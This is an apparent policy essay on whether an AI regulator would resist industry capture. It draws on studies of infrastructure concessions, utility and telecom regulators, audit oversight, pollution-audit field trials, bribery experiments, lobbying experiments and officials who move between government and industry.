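Regulators can long outlast their original purpose, and AI changes faster than most industries. Even visible capture can take decades to correct. The public could see that the Civil Aeronautics Board wasn't admitting new trunk carriers, yet Congress took four decades to vote to phase it out, in 1978. Critics had evidence from public records, but they still had to win a political fight against the airlines that benefited.

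Whether an agency is worth creating can depend on how quickly the government can correct severe capture. In the example, the agency produces 31 a year if capture is mild (k = 0.1) and loses 14 a year if it is severe (k = 0.6). If the two cases are equally likely and the agency is permanent, the average is 8.5, below the 15 from informal pressure. If the government can recognise severe capture, close the agency after five years and return to informal pressure, the average over ten years rises to 15.75, slightly better than informal pressure alone. If closing it takes seven years, the average falls to 12.85, and the government should not have created the agency.

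Mehta recommends a sunset clause, which would end the agency's powers unless legislators periodically renewed them. This would make a failed regulator easier to close, but it would also help companies that want no regulator, because they would only have to prevent a vote, which is usually easier than winning one. An alternative is a fixed review with a published evaluation, after which the agency continues unless legislators vote to close it. This would avoid that danger but make a captured agency harder to remove. The better choice depends on whether companies are more likely to want the agency to protect them or to want it closed.

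### A tool for the government in power

An agency can also serve politicians at the industry's expense. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel fears that an American review before release would drift the same way. An administration that first asked for safeguards against cyberattacks might later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

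Dickinson adds that no agency can pursue every violation, so officials can choose to enforce rules against their opponents. He cites a 1983 study by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, who found that the Federal Trade Commission's policies shifted as the congressional committees overseeing it changed. Legal independence offers limited protection. For example, President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025.

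But governments can pressure AI companies without a dedicated regulator. In June 2026, a month after Loesel wrote, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by the department's centre, but Mehta warns that a future government could inherit a voluntary reporting system and make it coercive. A statute can at least restrict what officials do with companies' data and give companies a right to challenge decisions in court, and Mehta recommends both.

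This reply works better for some regulators than for others. An agency that inspects and fines companies has to find a violation before it can punish anyone, but one that must approve every release can cause a costly delay by doing nothing. A hostile administration would therefore gain leverage over every new model. The danger of political control is a strong reason to hesitate over licensing, but a weaker reason to oppose inspections and mandatory reporting.

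### Lobbying as a democratic right

Private contact between companies and officials can be proper, though supporters of a regulator sometimes write as if it never is. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a company may have good reasons to speak privately. For example, an engineer who explains a security flaw to an official shouldn't have to publish instructions for exploiting it.

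A regulator doesn't have to restrict this right. It can meet companies in private and publish a summary of what they asked for, leaving out dangerous technical details. Companies would also keep the right to lobby everyone else, which is a harder problem. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. If the regulator existed, a chief executive could use such a call to ask the president to replace its head, and the request might never appear in the agency's records.

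A formal agency would therefore add a visible channel of influence without closing the hidden ones, but it would make some private requests harder to carry out. If a president agreed to weaken a binding safety rule, the agency would have to propose the change, respond to critics and defend the result in court. To stop the agency from enforcing the rule, however, the president might only need to speak privately with its head.

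## Comparisons of sectors and countries with and without a regulator

If statutes, public records and court challenges limit what companies can get from officials, private influence should do less damage where there is a regulator. AI regulation is too new to test this, so the evidence comes from water, roads, electricity, telephones, auditing and chemicals. Most of the studies measure prices, staffing, pollution or contract changes rather than capture itself, and an improvement in any of these could have other causes.

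### Contracts that companies reopen

From the late 1980s, Latin American governments granted private companies concessions to run water systems, roads, ports and power networks. Under a concession, which usually lasts 20 to 30 years, the company invests, collects payments from users and hands the assets back at the end. Once a company had won the contract and no longer faced rivals, it could ask for better terms from officials who knew much less about its costs. Some of these requests were legitimate, since a currency crash can ruin a sound contract. But a company that bids low expecting to raise its prices later is using private bargaining to escape the terms on which it won.

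In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, Guasch (2004) examined nearly 1,000 concessions awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. Companies and governments renegotiated 61 percent of the contracts where no regulatory body existed and 17 percent where one did. After controlling for other differences, such as economic shocks and contract design, he estimated that a regulator lowered the probability of renegotiation by 20 to 40 percentage points.

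The gap between 61 and 17 percent could arise even if regulators had no effect, because governments that create regulators differ in other ways from governments that don't. Statisticians call this problem selection. Suppose companies reopen 10 percent of contracts in countries with reliable courts and 60 percent elsewhere, with or without a regulator. If 80 of every 100 regulated contracts are in countries with reliable courts, but only 20 of every 100 unregulated ones, companies will reopen 20 percent of the regulated contracts and 50 percent of the unregulated ones, even though the regulators have no effect.

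Differences between industries could mislead in the same way. Renegotiation affected 74 percent of water concessions and 55 percent of transport concessions, but only 10 percent in electricity and 1 percent in telecommunications. If regulators were more common in the industries with less renegotiation, they would appear to reduce it even if they had no effect. Guasch reports, however, that the patterns are similar within sectors.

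*Renegotiation of concession contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2008) is a narrower study that deals with some of this. It used 307 water and transport concessions from 1989 to 2000 in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002, the working version). The parties had renegotiated 162 of the contracts, and the company alone had started the process in 53 cases. Company-led renegotiations are the most likely to reflect pressure from industry, and they were rarer where a regulator already existed when the concession began. In the simplest version of the model, a contract with a 10 percent chance of a company-led renegotiation in a given year without a regulator would have had about a 0.5 percent chance with one.

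This large effect rests on few events. Nearly all the company-led cases were in transport, and most were in Argentina and Colombia. The result largely held when Guasch and colleagues gave each country its own baseline, which removes lasting national differences such as the quality of the courts. It was weaker when they allowed for riskier projects having different contract terms, and it lost statistical significance in three of five versions. They suggest that regulators prevent trouble partly by writing better contracts, in which case adjusting for contract terms would hide part of the regulators' effect. They also assume that the existence of a regulator doesn't depend on how likely renegotiation is. That could easily be false if governments that were already good at managing contracts were also more likely to set up regulators.

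Renegotiation is an imperfect measure of industry influence. Guasch and Straub (2009), in *Corruption and concession renegotiations*, found that companies led more renegotiations in more corrupt countries, while governments led fewer, as one would expect if companies were exploiting compliant officials. But a lack of renegotiation can also be a bad sign. Guasch reports that the parties reopened 46 percent of contracts won by competitive bidding, excluding telecommunications, and only 8 percent of those negotiated directly between officials and one company. He explains that a company dealing directly with officials could obtain generous terms at the start and had no reason to ask for more. An agency that gave away too much in the original contract would therefore look successful on this measure.

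Politicians can also reopen contracts for their own ends. The regional government of Pernambuco, Brazil, cut the tolls on a private road shortly before elections. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2005), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, found that regulators also reduced government-led renegotiation, though the effect was about half as large, and that they mattered most where governance was weak. Regulators therefore seem to have restrained both governments and companies. It is less clear whether they needed legal independence to do so. Guasch's estimates of the effect of a regulator's autonomy changed sign from one version to the next, perhaps because fewer than 20 percent of the region's sectors had an independent regulator.

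### Electricity companies and corrupt politicians

Even if companies can influence officials whether or not an agency exists, an agency may help by adding another office that companies must get past. *Do Infrastructure Reforms Reduce the Effect of Corruption?* (Wren-Lewis, 2015) models this idea. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, a low-cost company pays an official, here a politician, to let it pose as a high-cost one. The company spends part of the extra money on staff it doesn't need. An independent regulator, who also knows the true costs, sometimes blocks the deal.

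The model's conclusion depends partly on its assumption that the regulator can refuse an excessive payment a politician wants to allow, but can't grant one an honest politician has refused. Wren-Lewis acknowledges that without this restriction, creating a regulator could reduce or increase corruption. An agency captured by the company would increase it, so only data can show which outcome is more common.

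The data cover 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries from 1995 to 2007, and 66 of them gained an independent regulator during that period. The outcome is the number of workers a company employed relative to the customers it served and the power it sold. According to the 2013 working version by Wren-Lewis, a rise of one standard deviation in a country's corruption score was associated with 19 percent more workers at state-owned companies without an independent regulator, compared with about 6 percent more at those with one.

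At the average level of corruption, having an agency made no measurable difference. Taken literally, the estimates imply that in a country one standard deviation cleaner than average, a company under an agency would have employed about 10 percent more workers than one without. This makes it hard to apply the result to well-governed countries. The estimates also weaken the claim that agencies fail where officials are easiest to influence, because these agencies seemed to help most there.

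The agencies' design mattered too. Wren-Lewis used an index of accountability, autonomy and transparency to separate the worst 30 percent of agencies from the rest. At average corruption, the poorly designed agencies were associated with about 13 percent more workers than having no agency, and the better ones with about 10 percent fewer. The 30 percent cutoff made this contrast largest, though the contrast held at other cutoffs. Both groups of agencies weakened the link between corruption and the number of workers by the same amount.

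Comparing each company with itself over time removes fixed differences between countries, but governments often create a regulator as part of a package of reforms, and Wren-Lewis warns that the other reforms could explain the results. The finding about corruption also lost its statistical significance when the effect of creating an agency was allowed to vary by country, so it depends heavily on comparing more corrupt countries with less corrupt ones. Cutting surplus workers doesn't necessarily benefit the public, because a company's owners may keep the savings.

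### How independent a regulator needs to be

In European telecommunications, the question was how well regulators could resist governments that owned part of the industry. In the late 1990s, new telephone companies needed to connect their customers' calls to the former monopoly's network, at a price that regulators oversaw. A high price protected the former monopoly. Many governments still held shares in it, so they had a financial reason to want the price high.

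Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared these prices in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. They scored each regulator on 12 formal features, including fixed terms for its members, adequate staff and a role for the legislature in appointments. With a regulator of average independence, a fully state-owned company received 0.382 euro cents more per minute than a fully private one. One additional safeguard reduced that advantage by 0.344 cents, nearly all of it. For fully private companies, additional safeguards made little or no difference.

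These estimates are fragile. They come from about 100 observations, many of which repeat the previous year's rules. A simpler calculation gives 0.199 cents for each safeguard instead of 0.344. Edwards and Waverman prefer the larger figure because it is meant to correct for hidden differences between countries. But the correction uses each regulator's rank on the same index, so it can't remove a difference that moved a country from one third of the ranking to another. A separate test that used only changes within countries also found lower prices as safeguards increased.

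Formal rules are also an incomplete measure of independence. Britain scored only moderately on the index, although most industry experts considered its telecom regulator the European benchmark. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries without a tradition of leaving regulators alone adopt more written rules to compensate. If so, simple comparisons would understate what the rules achieve. The index also measures independence from ministers. One of its items is whether the regulator is funded by industry fees or government money, and a regulator that relies on fees to be freer from politicians may become more dependent on companies.

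Voters can also put pressure on regulators. Some American states elect the commissioners who set electricity prices, while in others politicians appoint them. Besley and Coate, in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), argue that few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, so a governor can appoint commissioners who suit the companies without losing many votes. A candidate for commissioner has little else to campaign on and will do better by promising to favour consumers. The paper's data support this, as residential electricity prices are lower in states that elect their regulators. Edwards and Waverman point out that investors may then worry about arbitrary pressure from voters instead of ministers.

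States rarely change how they choose commissioners, so this result depends mainly on comparing states that may differ in other ways, such as their political traditions. Low prices can also harm consumers later if companies stop investing. For AI, the argument about attention matters more than the prices, because a president would probably appoint the head of an American agency.

### Auditing before and after a public inspector

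Until 2002, the American firms that audit companies' published accounts largely checked one another's work, through a peer review programme run by their professional association. After the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals, Congress replaced this arrangement for auditors of listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies.

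*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors in countries that allowed inspections by the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, with auditors in countries that refused them. All of them audited foreign companies listed in the United States, which required them to register with the PCAOB. Auditors in countries open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. These differences appeared only after inspections became possible.

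The timing makes it less likely that lasting national differences explain the result. But governments chose whether to admit the inspectors, and those that did may have been tightening their own rules at the same time. Auditors who expect an inspection may also issue more warnings to protect themselves, whether or not their clients deserve them.

Investors seem to have trusted the accounts more. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings news after the new regime reached a company. Companies came under the regime at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. This helps to separate the effect of the inspections from that of the act's other reforms, which took effect around the same period. Lamoreaux's results suggest that audits improved too, which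 makes it less likely that the greater trust was the false reassurance that critics of weak regulators fear.

The replacement of peer review is the closest case in these studies to the choice facing AI policy, because a public body took over from an industry that had policed itself. The change didn't remove industry's influence. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC after some of its senior staff used leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect. One of the people who leaked it was a board employee hoping for a job at the firm. Investigators could identify the offence because the board had an inspection plan and confidentiality rules that its employees were breaking.

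The board has also proved politically vulnerable. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it and transferred its work to the SEC, but the provision didn't survive the Senate. The board's opponents then replaced its leadership without a vote in Congress, when its chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's chairman.

### Voluntary codes in the chemical industry

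After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies faced strong public pressure. The main American trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care, which committed its members to improving safety and reducing pollution. Members had to sign up, but in its early years, the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies for poor results.

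King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used public records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties, which let companies with poor records share the programme's good reputation without doing the work.

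Companies chose whether to join, so the members may have been the ones that found pollution hardest to reduce. Members and non-members also both had to obey environmental law and publish their emissions, so the study measures what a code adds to existing regulation, not how self-regulation compares with regulation. King and Lenox detected no added benefit, and a code would have to do far more where there was no regulator behind it.

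Government inspectors can make voluntary promises more credible. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these plants had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for and report their own violations. They were more likely to keep the promise when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had a poor compliance record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment.

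Inspectors don't choose plants at random, so some of the difference in behaviour at closely inspected plants may come from the kinds of plant they choose. Still, the finding about threats complicates the case for a forceful regulator, because it suggests that a voluntary programme achieves more when companies are inspected steadily than when they are frightened into joining. The finding about poor compliers is more troubling for a policy based on promises, because the companies with the worst records most need to change.

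Like Responsible Care, the accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and followed public alarm. If it brings in the outside auditors it promises, it will avoid one of the chemical programme's early weaknesses. It would still lack penalties, whose absence King and Lenox blamed for Responsible Care's failings, and inspectors, whose presence seemed to matter in Short and Toffel's study.

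### What carries over to AI

Edwards and Waverman cite a warning by Jon Stern and John Cubbin that countries are more likely to create effective regulators when they already favour the separation of powers and private investment. The economist Scott Wallsten went further, saying that in his own data on telephone companies, the existence of a separate regulator mostly indicated a country's willingness to reform. If they are right, simple comparisons overstate the benefits of regulators. But governments also tend to create agencies where an industry is already dangerous, which makes regulators look less effective. Without knowing which bias is stronger, researchers cannot safely correct the estimates in either direction.

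The same difficulty will affect any comparison between the European Union and the United States on AI. The two differ in their courts, their industries and how much they trust officials, so a safer record in the EU wouldn't show that the AI Office was responsible. Comparing the same developers before and after a new inspection power would be more informative, especially if the power reached some of them earlier than others, as the audit inspections did.

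Utilities differ from AI in ways that make them easier to regulate. A regulator can measure the price of a telephone call or count the workers at an electricity company, and neither changes much from one year to the next. Water companies also can't move their pipes elsewhere. An AI developer can threaten to withhold a model from a country or move new work abroad, which gives it more bargaining power over national regulators and ministers.

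Auditing is a closer match to AI. A few large firms audit most of the biggest companies, the judgements are technical, and a mistake may stay hidden until a company collapses. But PCAOB inspectors can check completed audits against accounting and auditing standards that the profession spent decades developing. Inspectors of AI models would have no such standards, so the results from auditing are better evidence of what inspection can achieve once standards exist than of whether a new AI agency could write them.

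## Field and laboratory experiments on inspectors and lobbying

A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem that weakened the comparisons between countries and industries. If researchers draw lots to decide which factories get a stricter auditor, the two groups should differ only by chance, so a large gap in their later behaviour probably comes from the auditor. But experiments can answer only narrow questions. Researchers have randomised auditors' pay, inspectors' visits and lobbyists' requests, but not whether an industry has a regulator.

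### Auditors whom factories hire

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered the more polluting factories to be audited every year, because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing. A private auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

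Each factory chose its own auditor and paid for the audit. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system for two years. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

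1. A lottery chose the auditor, and the factory had to accept the result.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

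For particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the old system reported 93 percent of factories as within the legal limit, but the engineers who repeated the measurements found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did, and the reforms cut that gap to about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories that weren't paying them.

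Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the drop, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters.

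The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave only the dirtiest factories much reason to change. The reforms didn't persuade more factories to file reports, and about 30 percent in each group filed none in the first year.

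Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still sell a favourable report, and without the lottery, auditors could still attract customers by being lenient. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers who repeated the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

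### Choosing which factories to inspect

In an overlapping trial, the same researchers tested whether more visits by the board's own inspectors would help, doubling the inspection rate for one group of factories and assigning the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly. The study's 2014 working version reports that inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these factories and to cite them for violations, but no more likely to find factories emitting at least five times the limit.

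When the board chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest, which could get ten visits a year, while half of all factories got less than one. Using a statistical model based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the board had poor information about pollution.

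The Gujarat results complicate one remedy from the economic models. Laffont and Tirole suggested limiting officials' discretion so that companies would gain less by influencing them. In Gujarat, taking away the inspectors' choice of target would have wasted most of their visits. But a well-connected factory would also try to exploit that discretion, because half the factories saw an inspector less than once a year. An agency could protect itself by choosing most targets and assigning a few visits by lottery. An AI regulator would have few enough frontier developers to inspect them all, so its discretion would be over which models and dangers to examine.

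### Village roads in Indonesia

Inspectors can be as corrupt as the people they inspect, so more inspections may only mean more officials to bribe. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that the agency would definitely audit them.

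To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. They compared the likely cost with the village's accounts. On average, 24 percent of reported spending was missing. When an audit was certain, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked public disgrace.

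Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom proof of theft. Audited projects also gave more jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, which suggests that some officials replaced theft with favours that were harder to fault. Companies overseen by an AI agency could similarly shift their efforts to whatever its rules don't cover.

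Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money by about 40 percent, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure significantly reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of the cost. The comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise steer them to their supporters.

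These results fit Stigler's argument that people seldom work to protect a benefit they share with many others. They also suggest that opening an AI agency's meetings to the public would achieve less than paying someone to check its work.

### Rotating officials in a bribery game

A bribe depends on trust, because neither side can go to court if the other breaks the deal. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in sensitive posts, partly to keep such trust from forming. Abbink tested this idea with students at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation* (1999), a working paper that became the 2004 article *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

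In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a company could offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency. The experimenter tripled any bribe the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of the two players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which helped the company and cost each of the 16 other players three talers. With a bribe of six talers and a corrupt decision, the two players ended up with 48 talers each, while the others lost 48 in total. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

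When the players changed partners at random each round, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the number of corrupt decisions caused by bribery fell by about two-thirds. The figures for fixed partners came from an earlier experiment, so Abbink didn't randomly assign players to the two versions. The instructions never mentioned bribery, which removed any moral discomfort that real officials might feel.

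Later experiments mostly support the result. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when they faced strangers. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) examined officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation didn't reduce the share of companies that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer.

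Rotation would be harder to arrange for AI. Abbink notes that it raises training costs and requires officials with broader skills. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so an official would soon return to a company from an earlier posting. The experiments concern secret payments, so they don't show whether rotation would weaken an outlook shared with industry, which officials could pick up from any of the developers.

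### Campaign donors and access to Congress

Researchers have also run randomised experiments on informal influence. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House representatives from one party, asking each to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned whether each email called these members "local campaign donors" or "local constituents".

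| Most senior person at the meeting | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Describing the visitors as donors barely changed their chance of getting a meeting, but it more than tripled their chance of meeting someone senior. The email didn't say that they had given to that politician. Only about 19 offices offered a senior official, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Kalla and Broockman note that offices may have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the issue.

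Access does not necessarily change decisions. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the trial, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the trial provides little evidence about how contributions affect legislation. A senior-level meeting is still valuable because it leaves the staff who attend with less time to hear from anyone else.

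Donors may have less of an advantage when officials have to follow a set procedure. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran an experiment on how municipalities in five American states complied with public records requests, and found no evidence that political donors got better access. This fits the argument for formal procedures, since the law obliges officials to respond to records requests but not to meeting requests. But city clerks differ from congressional staff in many other ways, and the experiment may have missed a real effect.

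### Lobbying over dinner and by email

Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Social Lobbying*, came closer to measuring a decision. A lobbying firm randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. It asked to meet one group in their offices, invited another to a restaurant and did not contact the third. At both meetings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support a policy and say so on social media. Legislators lobbied in restaurants were more likely to declare support than those lobbied in offices or not contacted.

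The size of the effect is uncertain. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, in Good Authority, gives the researchers' estimate as more than 25 percentage points, while *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes the same study as finding 12 points. The larger figure may refer to legislators who attended and the smaller one to everyone the firm invited. Dinner had the least effect on legislators whose views were far from the group's, so the lobbyists may have been prompting sympathisers to speak up more than changing minds. One of the study's four researchers is a partner at a lobbying firm.

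Camp and colleagues ran four trials in two other state legislatures and found no effect. In three of them, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked for a supportive tweet, which hardly anyone posted. In the fourth, a disabled veteran briefed legislators in person on some of 16 bills affecting veterans, while a member of the legislature's staff gave the same kind of briefing to others. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills without a briefing, 13.5 percent after the veteran's and 26.7 percent after the staff member's. Much of the staff member's lead over no briefing arose because random assignment gave that person bills that were more popular. After adjustment, the lead was four percentage points, which could be due to chance.

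The effect was clearer in an earlier trial with the same staff member, so legislators may well put more trust in information from someone without a client. That would be a modest argument for giving AI policymakers their own experts, whether or not those experts work for a regulator.

### From the trials to the case for a regulator

The trials in Gujarat and Indonesia improved existing oversight. They show that checking can reduce deception even where officials are often corrupt, but not that a new agency would do more good than the informal pressure it replaced. The lobbying trials don't show this either, because creating an AI regulator would not make politicians harder to lobby informally.

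None of the lobbying trials tested a large company trying to avoid regulation. Two involved education funding or veterans' benefits, and one involved a campaign to ban a chemical. The lobbyists wanted something visible, such as a public statement or a cosponsor. A developer that wants no safety rule may need only a committee chair who never schedules the bill, which won't appear in any public statement. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter most before anyone has written a bill, when politicians decide which problems to address, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also stressed agenda-setting. An experiment on that stage would be hard to design, because legislatures set few agendas and researchers couldn't easily identify bills that were never written.

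### Outside auditors for frontier developers

The September 2026 accord and the Illinois law call for outside auditors. If frontier developers choose and pay these auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

The small number of developers makes the conflict of interest worse. If an auditor earned all its income from five developers, at $2 million a year each, a damaging report on one could cost it a fifth of that income, or more if the other four also began looking for a more lenient auditor. Duflo and colleagues accept that a few large audit firms might protect their reputations better than many small ones, but they doubt that this is enough without oversight.

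Assigning auditors by lottery would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but it requires several competent auditors. Assignments also have to be long enough. An auditor in Gujarat spent about a day at a factory on each visit, while an AI auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems. Where auditors need time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A three-year assignment would let the auditor use what it had learned, and the developer still couldn't dismiss the auditor over an unfavorable report.

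Developers could pay fixed charges into a central pool, from which a public body would pay the auditors. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether companies that finance a pool gain influence over the people who run it. The auditors' fee also has to cover the work. In Gujarat, the market price was too low to pay for proper measurements, and a cheap AI audit might amount to reading the developer's own documents.

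Repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI oversight. A second engineer can test the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. A second team of AI auditors would need the exact version of the model that the first team examined. Even then, two good teams testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may use different prompts and tools, and honestly disagree. A bonus for agreement would encourage auditors to run only standard tests, which developers can prepare for. It might be better to reward auditors for confirmed failures that others missed, though none of these trials has tested that.

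Even an accurate audit has little effect unless someone acts on it. Factories in Gujarat cut pollution mainly where the board was likely to shut them down, and the AI accord has no comparable penalty. The board could also require a factory to accept an auditor it hadn't chosen. An industry association could run the lottery and the pool for AI, but developers could leave the scheme after a report they disliked.

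## Statistical studies of officials who move between government and industry

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to go easy on it, much as an auditor who depends on a factory for next year's contract has a reason to overlook this year's pollution. Researchers can't randomly assign job offers to officials, so they compare officials who later moved to industry with those who stayed in government, or study what happened after a law made moving less attractive.

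*Foot Out the Door* identifies 692 people who became lobbyists after holding policy posts in the executive branch under George W. Bush or Barack Obama, about 6.5 percent of the officials in such posts who left government. This figure understates how many went to work for industry, because officials can also join a law firm or a regulated company without registering as lobbyists.

### Two theories of why industry hires officials

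Under the leniency theory, companies hire former officials for their contacts or as a reward for past favours. The job then works like the hidden payment in Laffont and Tirole's model, except that the company and the official never need to discuss it. Under the expertise theory, companies want people who understand the rules and apply them well, so an ambitious official does best by being visibly tough and competent. Zheng explains in *The revolving door* that scholars developed the expertise theory because repeated studies found either no clear sign of capture or that officials who moved to industry had been more aggressive than their colleagues.

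A government lawyer prosecuting a company for accounting fraud may want to join a private law firm. The lawyer has an incentive to make friends and avoid giving offence if the firm wants someone who can phone old colleagues, but if it wants someone who knows how the government builds a case, the best way to demonstrate that knowledge is to win a large penalty.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) point out in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that, even under the expertise theory, officials might favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for help with them.

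The theories predict different patterns:

| What researchers can observe | If officials court employers | If officials display their skill |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the firm that later hired the official | More lenient | No special leniency |
| Enforcement by officials who later left for industry | Weaker than by those who stayed | Stronger than by those who stayed |
| Departures to industry during strict enforcement | Fewer | More |
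| Response to a law that makes leaving less attractive | Officials get tougher | Officials get less tough |

The same patterns can have other causes. A talented lawyer may win bigger penalties and receive more job offers without having tried to impress anyone. An examiner who admires a firm may treat it well and later apply to work there.

### Patents for future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all these employers were law firms that file applications for inventors and pay much more than the patent office. The office assigns applications almost at random within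 each technical speciality, so examiners can't pick out a favoured firm's easiest cases.

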